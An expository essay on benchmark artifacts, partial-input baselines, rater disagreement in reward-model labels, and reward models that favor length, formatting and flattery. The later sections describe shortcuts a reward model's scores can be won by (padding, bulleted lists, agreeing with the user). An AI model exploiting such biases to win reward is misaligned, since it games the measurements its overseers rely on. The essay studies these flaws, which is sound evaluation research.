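Each SNLI example pairs a caption with a sentence, and nobody can tell whether the sentence contradicts the caption without reading both. Yet a program that read only the sentences got 63% of the way from guessing to the best result.

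Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, and stress that they don't make any single example wrong. The patterns come from which examples people wrote, so checking the labels again would not remove them. Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) tried two methods in which a program paired the sentences and workers only labeled them. Models trained on these pairs did no better on other data than models trained on sentences that workers wrote.

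A successful baseline doesn't always reveal an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten collections, and in six it did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six included hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The model scored 86.6% on that collection, above the best published score for a model that read both sentences (80.6%), partly because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world. In another, many of the false hypotheses were ungrammatical, which is a flaw in the data. Someone has to read the examples to distinguish these causes, because the scores alone don't.

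### Recognizing the writer

Some habits are specific to one writer. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. On one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions called OpenBookQA, adding the writer's identity to the model's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. A model could also identify OpenBookQA's most productive writer, who wrote 24% of the examples, from the text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8 (1 is perfect).

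As with the two cameras, a random split leaves each writer's habits in both the training set and the test set. The remedy is to put all of a writer's examples in one set or the other. Geva and colleagues did this with five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with random splits of the same size.

A drop could also mean that the held-out people write harder questions. To check this, the team held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping the set the same size. If the questions were just harder, this should help little. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and on a set of common-sense questions, so the models had needed training examples from that writer. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI.

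Splitting by annotator catches individual quirks but can miss habits that many workers share. In MultiNLI, such shared habits mean that many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A model that has learned to treat "nothing" as a sign of contradiction will do well on sentences from a new worker who has the same habit. A hypothesis-only baseline can catch these shared habits.

### Whether the full model takes the shortcut

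A full model may not use the same shortcut as a successful baseline. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an "Easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a "Hard" part, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the Hard part by construction, so 72.7% is also good evidence that the full model used the premise.

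Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that simple models had labeled correctly, probably because of artifacts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one she was on its back in the Sahara.

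A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label, which is now wrong. But a full-input model gave the new label about 73% of the time, compared with 91% accuracy on the ordinary test. It did worst, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding details, and the model may have still treated those details as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. So the model used the premise, but the artifacts probably still influenced it somewhat. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied similar tests to more tasks and found that reliance on such cues varies with the task and the data.

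### Artifacts that need both halves

Partial-input baselines can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences. In an invented collection of 400 pairs, some sentences use British spelling and some American.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows | Doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | British | 100 | 0 |
| British | American | 0 | 100 |
| American | British | 0 | 100 |
| American | American | 100 | 0 |

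Of the 200 pairs with a British premise, 100 hypotheses follow and 100 don't, and the same is true of the American premises. So a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than 50%. But a program that checks whether the two spellings match will always be right, even though it ignores what the words mean.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI on the same principle, with a code word in each sentence. They also found a milder case in the real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the first model had missed. For instance, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly chose contradiction. In the similar training captions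 the model drew on, children near a camera were usually smiling.

Word overlap is another artifact of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues report that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, probably because workers made entailments by deleting words from the premise. If the three labels are equally common, a rule that labels every such pair an entailment is right 8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 96%, of the time. The rule applies to only 3% of pairs, but no hypothesis-only model could apply it, because it requires the premise.

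### Multiple choice without the question

Developers now test language models mostly on harder material, much of it multiple choice. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. The model scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, against 25% for guessing. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options instead of four, against 10% for guessing. Reward models can be tested similarly, by giving them a response without its prompt.

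A language model wrote the additional wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the right ones easier to spot. Text that language models write on request seems to contain patterns much like those in the crowd workers' text. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test set and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

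But answering correctly without the question sometimes takes skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, with no special training. GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks. One model chose "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed once the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC and answered correctly, they had guessed the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

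Working out a question from its answer options is impressive, but a science test isn't supposed to measure that ability. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

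Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues' *Mirage* (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on questions from six tests of visual understanding, with the images and videos removed. The models weren't told that anything was missing, and on average they kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. These percentages exaggerate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is normally right 80% of the time would keep 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that to 57%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

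The team also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the 2018 classifiers, it could use patterns in how people or programs had written the questions.

A model may answer without the picture because it knows the subject or because it has learned the test's patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these causes in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by applying cross-validation to the test itself. They train a text-only model on four fifths of the questions and answers and score it on the rest. The score before training reflects what the model already knew, and the gain from training reflects patterns in the test.

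On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college subjects, the score hardly changed (34.2 before training and 33.6 after), although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. GPT-4o probably answered most of those from knowledge.

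*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found a similar contrast in text. Given only the hypotheses, current language models kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, they kept 64% to 89% without the passages containing the evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedicine they had already learned in training.

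Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, but many of those questions may have needed the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by chance on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The cleaning also lowers scores. GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the cleaning had removed every question it answered correctly without them. As with the Hard part of SNLI, a model that repeated its earlier answers would score 0%. The cleaned scores are therefore useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge.

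Questions can be written from the start to need the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy on the easiest form of the questions fell by 34 to 61 points when the researchers removed the image.

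## Reward models for helpfulness, writing and research taste

People mostly agree on whether one sentence contradicts another, so a model that predicts the label from only one of the sentences is still predicting something definite, though by an unsound method. It is less clear that reward models have anything definite to predict. Their labels record which of two responses a rater preferred, and developers name the resulting score after a quality such as helpfulness. If the raters were judging different things, that name may not refer to any single quality, however well the model predicts their choices.

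### From choices to scores

Developers train a reward model by showing raters a prompt with two responses and asking which is better. The raters follow guidelines that often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. In the usual design, which Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Probing Preference Representations*, a language model reads the prompt and one response and turns them into a list of numbers. A final layer combines those numbers into a single score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts two scores into a probability:

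P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

In an example from Huo and colleagues, the prompt is a question about what mitochondria do. One reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long one that wrongly said they make proteins from messenger RNA. The formula converts this difference into a 90% chance that a rater will prefer the short answer. But that answer was both more accurate and more concise, and we can't tell from the two scores which of these mattered. The raters' choices are just as ambiguous because, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety,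 politeness and clarity but records only which answer they prefer.

The formula also assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by about 1. A and C then differ by about 2, which implies that A beats C 88% of the time, though real raters may not behave this way.

### Three groups and no best response

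Suppose that three equally large groups of raters rank three responses as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Given the first two majorities, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 33% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three majorities. Each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so training gives all three the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

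If one rater from each group votes on each pair, there are nine votes. The best single ranking, such as A > B > C, predicts five of them: two for A over B, two for B over C and one for A over C. A table listing the majority's choice for each pair predicts six. The table predicts better, but it doesn't identify a best response, because for each response, most raters prefer one particular alternative. Every rater is consistent, and "best according to group 1" means A, but "best" has no referent in this example unless we say for whom.

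Disagreement can distort the scores even without such a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or what aim they have in mind. They proved that standard training combines the resulting choices like the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

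For example, suppose 60% of raters rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A. Averaged over the other two responses, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C) and C wins 20%. Training therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The resulting ranking, B > A > C, predicts 67% of the votes, while A > B > C would predict 73%. If the developers had never collected comparisons with C, A would have come first. The scores thus depend partly on which other responses were in the data. Siththaranjan and his coauthors suggest estimating a range of scores for each response, because a wide range can indicate hidden disagreement.

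### How often experts disagree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured disagreement about whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another, which is an unusually hard question. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each posing a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Two pairs of researchers rated each proposal, with each person scoring it alone and then again after a discussion with their partner. Baig and his coauthors then checked whether each researcher preferred the same proposals as the two people in the other pair.

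Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. In the other four fifths, the scores show no sign of a standard shared by both pairs of researchers.

The team also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement.

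| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work more generally | 23% |
| Different views of a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
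| Other | 19% |

Clearer proposals, careful reading and a literature search should remove the 32% of disagreements caused by confusing text, misreading and ignorance of earlier work. Carrying out the research could settle many of the disagreements about whether a technique will work. But two researchers who weigh novelty and importance differently may know all the same facts and still prefer different proposals. The meaning of "a good research proposal" therefore seems partly definite and partly dependent on whose priorities count.

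### Ceilings on accuracy

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and the label records the choice of one rater picked at random. The best possible prediction is A, which will be right 80% of the time. Two raters picked at random will agree less often, 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

If two random raters agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting one rater's choices lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2. The ceiling is lowest if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if they split in the same proportion on every pair. With 77% agreement, it is between 77% and 87%. A model can therefore outscore the average rater just by predicting what most raters choose, without being a better judge of quality.

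A low score doesn't prove that a model has reached the ceiling set by rater disagreement. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on human choices that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless, and the AUROC stayed below 0.74. When they added four measurements of each response (its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt), the AUROC rose to as much as 0.84. A program computed all four from text the models already had, so the models had been missing usable information, and rater disagreement can't account for the whole shortfall.

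High agreement doesn't prove that the label names anything definite. Raters can agree because they read the same guidelines or belong to the same profession. The ten researchers in *TASTE* came from one fellowship program and one research center, so their shared preferences may partly reflect what was fashionable there. Baig and colleagues use agreement as their standard because they think nothing better exists for work this hard to verify. Carrying out some of the preferred and rejected proposals and comparing the results would give stronger evidence, though someone would still have to decide which results were more valuable.

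### Creative writing without the obvious mistakes

Most people accept some standards for helpfulness, such as whether a factual answer is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests how well models predict people's preferences about creative writing without such standards. Twenty language models wrote stories, poems, advertisements and other texts. The researchers removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

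| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four reward models that output only a score | 52.7% on average |
| Fourteen general-purpose language models | 53.9% on average |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | 50.3% to 81.8%, depending on model and language |

The paper concludes that predicting subjective preferences may require written reasoning, and its abstract gives the accuracy of models that reason in writing first as 81.8%. Only one model reached that figure, and only in English; the average over the three models and two languages is 64.6%. Reasoning alone can't explain the best result, because another model of the same size that also reasons first scored 56.8% in English, and general-purpose models designed for reasoning did no better than other general-purpose models.

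The average of 52.7% is also misleading because it hides differences between models. One of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%. Two others have nearly identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, though leaving one of them out would raise the average by less than a point. The paper also emphasizes swings between genres, such as scores of 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Those scores are 2/11 and 9/11, and nearly all the others for that genre are also multiples of 1/11, so the genre probably has only 11 pairs. Big swings are to be expected with so few.

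The labels follow some pattern, because no model could have predicted 81.8% of 1,200 pairs correctly if the annotators' preferences had been pure noise, unless it had seen the answers. But that pattern might not be creative quality. The researchers say they matched the lengths of the texts, but among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be close if the texts in each pair had been about equally long. Instead, the difference in length within pairs must have had a standard deviation of at least 1,802 − 593 = 1,209, whatever the average lengths were. The rules for choosing pairs also didn't balance which language model had written the winner, so a judge might do well by recognizing the style of the stronger models.

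Those rules also don't establish how well the annotators agreed. At least two of the three annotators had to prefer the same text, but if nobody gives a tie, two out of three always will, even if all three are guessing. The required gap of at least one point on the scoring scale makes the rule somewhat stricter. A better check would be to ask a fourth annotator about each pair and count how often that annotator chose the same winner as the first three.

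Newer models have produced similar results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 526 of the pairs. Seven of the models had accuracies between 51% and 64%, with a margin of error of about four points. Most did better than chance, but none came close to the best reward model.

### Research taste on 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' scores into a benchmark by keeping only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgments. They let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The team estimated that people would choose it 77% of the time, based on comparing the labels with scores from researchers in the other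 discussion pair. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, people agreed with the label 83% of the time.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of the 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The human estimate, from 85 pairs, has an interval of about 68% to 86%. The gap of 17 points is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals and one badly judged proposal can affect up to ten pairs.

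Choosing the best of 19 models also favors a lucky one. If all 19 had guessed independently, with one guess per pair, there would be about a 50% chance that the best one got at least 55 of the 92 pairs right. The actual scores average over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, which reduces the role of luck. Fable 5 did better when it had more time to reason (48% at the lowest setting and 60% at the highest), which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing.

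Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, it was right 69% of the time, or on about 51. If the team measured both figures in the same way, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The likely reason, according to the team, is that the models focused on how well a proposal answered the prompt, although the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and researchers therefore comes from the models judging by a different standard.

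Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The labels may also be hasty. In *TASTE*, researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post about the paper calculated the same figure and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

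*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by how much compute a researcher needs for experiments to reach a given result on a fixed problem. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempts by human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *TASTE*, by contrast, the best model does worse than human experts. The results are compatible because choosing a proposal and running experiments with little compute are different skills. Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, but *TasteVal* doesn't test that.

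Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In *TastyBench*, the standard is how quickly a paper gathers citations. Someone could do well by one of these standards and poorly by another, for instance by proposing a good idea that nobody else pursued that year.

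Each of these targets is more definite than "research taste", so each result should be reported under the narrower name. Even one part of taste, such as novelty, can be hard to define. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts on an idea's novelty.

### When two reward models agree

If two separately trained reward models give similar scores, that might be evidence that both measure the quality they are named after. Christian and colleagues compared how ten leading open reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and there were about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The rankings differed a great deal, even between models from the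 same developer, so Christian and colleagues warn against treating reward models as interchangeable.

These models usually score responses very different from a one-word answer, and they might agree more on those. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two reward models to rank 18 chatbots by their answers to 500 everyday queries. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25.

For coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, the corresponding correlations were 0.96, 0.99 and 0.84. In these three areas, Li and colleagues had fitted both rankings partly to the same set of right and wrong answers, which raises the correlations. Comparisons based on reward-model scores alone gave about 0.42, 0.62 and 0.35. With only 18 chatbots, the intervals are too wide to establish that agreement is highest in mathematics and lowest on everyday queries, though that order would make sense because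 it is clearest in mathematics what a good answer is. The correlation of 0.25, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.64.

One of the reward models was also worse at predicting human choices that neither was trained on, so some of the disagreement between the two models comes from its errors rather than from vagueness in the target.

High agreement would be hard to interpret because reward models often share their origins. The ten that Christian and colleagues studied came from five developers, but all ten started from a version of Llama or Gemma. Developers also reuse the same collections of human choices. Suppose a pattern inherited from a common base model makes up 80% of the variation in each of two models' scores, and the rest is independent noise. The two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.80 even if both are unrelated to helpfulness. For this reason, Campbell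 and Fiske asked for agreement between different methods.

Christian and colleagues found that the reward models tended to give low scores to words for groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content. The models' agreement on those scores is evidence of a shared bias rather than of accuracy about human values.

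Because these models share so much, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement would be. It still doesn't show that the target is indefinite, because at least one of the models may be bad. A more convincing comparison would use reward models with different base models and different raters, and check each against people's choices. Christian and colleagues did part of this by comparing the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between people, things and ideas. They report some alignment, along with biases in the reward models.

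The labels should also be independent. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the correct answers in another recent benchmark came from a language model. A judge can do well on such a benchmark by sharing that model's tendencies.

### Splitting a vague target into criteria

A developer could accept all of this and propose that judges use a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of choosing the "better" response. Judges would then assess whether a report covers the main sources, whether its claims are accurate and whether its conclusions follow. They may agree on these points even if they disagree about overall quality, and a model can learn to predict each judgment.

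Some evidence supports this. In *TASTE*, giving the models the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but three other models gained only 1 to 5 points. Chen and colleagues tried rubrics on several kinds of long text. The table shows how a rubric changed the accuracy of seven language models.

| What the judge had to match | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
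|---|---|
| Expert scores for an existing set of research reports | +11 to +31 |
| Expert scores for a new set of research reports | −1 to +13 |
| Expert rankings of scientific surveys, by structure | −7 to +30 |
| Expert rankings of the same surveys, by content | −18 to 0 |
| Preferences about creative writing | −1 to +5 |
| Judgments of insight in medical reviews | −12 to −1 |
| Whether a final answer is correct | −4 to +3 |

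The rubrics helped every model on the first set of reports but hurt every model on the content of surveys and on insight in medical reviews. For creative writing, six of the seven models changed by little more than a point. This is roughly what one would expect if some qualities are easier to list than others. Structure is easier to describe than insight, and a rubric that leaves out what experts value may lead a judge to give it less weight.

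The gain on research reports may come partly from rubrics producing fewer ties. The judges scored the reports one at a time, and Chen and colleagues counted a pair as wrong if a judge gave both reports the same score but the experts didn't. A rubric with several criteria can make such ties less common and raise accuracy for that reason alone. Rubrics made little difference when the judges had to decide whether a final answer was correct, but showing them reference material raised their accuracy by between 11 and 40 points. The meaning of "correct" was already clear in that task, but the judges lacked information.

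Adding examples to a rubric can make a model's predictions worse. When Baig and colleagues gave the models some of the researchers' earlier preferences along with the rubric, Kimi K3 reached 66%, but Opus 5 fell to 41%, from 51% with the rubric alone. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that does this is learning to predict individual raters, like the models in Geva and colleagues' study of question writers.

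Splitting the target also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will capture each part. Huo and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could read six qualities from reward models' internal numbers: helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On helpfulness, the classifiers were 63% to 75% accurate for 11 reward models and 60% to 66% accurate for ordinary language models without reward training. Always choosing the more common label would score about 58%. Reward training seems to add some information about helpfulness, but not much. On complexity, most scores were around 91%, but five reward models scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers were just giving the more common label every time. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models often struggle to capture several qualities at once.

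Even if every criterion is measured perfectly, someone has to combine the measurements. Suppose the three groups in the earlier cycle are three criteria, and the proposals rank as follows: A, B, C for importance; B, C, A for tractability; and C, A, B for novelty. If first place is worth three points, second two and third one, all three proposals have six points. Doubling the weight on importance puts A first, while doubling it on tractability puts B first. A developer can choose weights, publish them and get a definite score. But the researchers in *TASTE* sometimes disagreed about the weights, and for them a high score would mean only that a proposal fits the developer's priorities.

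## Reward models that prefer length, formatting and flattery

A reward model can predict which response raters will pick without using the qualities they cared about. Long answers, bulleted lists and agreement with the user are easy to detect, so a model can score well by detecting them if they are more common in winning responses than in losing ones. Prasann Singhal and colleagues documented this for length in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that longer responses were over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. Developers have since tried to train reward models not to favor length, and some newer models favor short responses too much.

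### What a length rule leaves open

Suppose each label is one rater's choice and raters split 75% to 25% on every pair, which caps accuracy at 75%. Suppose also that a reward model matches 72% of the labels, and a rule that always picks the longer response matches 65%. Guessing matches 50%, so the length rule gets 15 of the 25 percentage points available above chance, or 60%.

This doesn't show that the reward model uses length, because the 15 points depend only on the labels and the word counts. A rule that agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs predicts 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of the labels. By the same arithmetic, the reward model agrees with the majority on 94% of pairs, and two very different models could both do that.

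| Agreement with the majority | Most raters prefer the longer response (80% of pairs) | Most raters prefer the shorter response (20% of pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores length | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Model that leans on length | 100% | 70% | 94% |

Even the model that ignores length picks the longer response in 76% of pairs, simply because most raters usually like that response better.

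One check compares a model's accuracy on pairs where the longer response won with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the difference to measure length bias. In the example, the model that ignores length would score 87% on the first group but only 44% on the second, because 20 of every 35 labels in the second group come from raters in the minority. The model that leans on length would score 95% and 30%. A large difference therefore does not prove length bias unless one also knows how divided the raters were.

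A better test is to change only the length of a response. If padding raises the score, the reward model responds to length, or to something that came with the padding. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved in *RRM* that ordinary preference data can't always replace this test. If length and quality are perfectly correlated in the data, a model that rewards length fits the labels as well as one that rewards quality.

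Simple rules work on real data, but better on some datasets than on others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. In the choices that Anthropic collected, however, Oprea and Bâra found that length and their three other measurements each had only a weak effect alone.

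### Scores without the prompt

A response-only model is a partial-input baseline that omits the user's prompt. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a reward model that predicted which of two questions about a text was harder. Its accuracy was 70.69% with the text and 63.66% without it. The wording of the questions alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain over chance.

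Researchers can also test a trained reward model by giving it the wrong prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took response pairs from a reward model's training data and replaced their prompts with others from the same data. The gaps between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses stayed centered near their original values. This can happen because the same two responses rarely appear under a second prompt in training, so a model can learn to widen the gap between their scores without using the prompt. Most of the reasons for preferring one response should disappear when both are off topic, though some of the gap may be legitimate, since a rude or garbled response is bad under almost any prompt.

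The scores can mislead here because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change how its responses compare, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. If two responses both score three points lower when paired with a wrong prompt, the model's scores clearly depend on the prompt, but the same response still ranks higher.

*RMGAP* (2026) has a stricter design. Each item has four responses in different styles and a separate prompt asking for each style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it could be right in at most half of the comparisons. Two recent reward models from the Skywork series averaged 70% and 68%, so they must use the prompt, though they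 still often pick a style that the user didn't ask for.

A response can reveal its prompt, so a high response-only score doesn't always mean that the data are flawed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that adding the prompt to their model's input did not improve its predictions of people's choices. They suggest that an answer beginning "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already contains the important part of the request.

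Liu and colleagues tried to make reward models depend on the prompt by adding mismatched responses to the training data. In these examples, a response to the right prompt always beats a response to another prompt, and two mismatched responses tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. But the method can't guarantee that length stops affecting the scores. A flexible network could satisfy all the new examples by checking whether a response is on topic, and still choose the longer of two on-topic responses.

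### Holding style constant

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 2024 its operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for style. The usual formula explains each vote by the difference in strength between the chatbots, and the adjusted one adds terms for differences in style. With length alone it would be:

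log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × (length of A − length of B)

The fitted strengths then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers were equally long.

Movva and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to votes from the site. With the difference in length held constant, responses with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win, and responses that refused the request were 31 points less likely to win. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the link between formatting and votes, though Movva and colleagues caution that such features may not cause the votes.

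The same adjustment works on reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested several on pairs of short scenarios and found that each extra token raised a scenario's log-odds of winning by 0.07 to 0.14. Ten extra tokens would raise an even chance of winning to between 67% and 80%. Accuracy at equal length still stayed within 3 points of the original accuracy, because the right and wrong scenarios were almost equally long (14.4 and 14.7 words on average). So a reward model can rely on length even when length contributes almost nothing to its score on a test. A length rule would have been nearly useless on these pairs, unlike in the invented example, where it scored well even though the model might not have used it.

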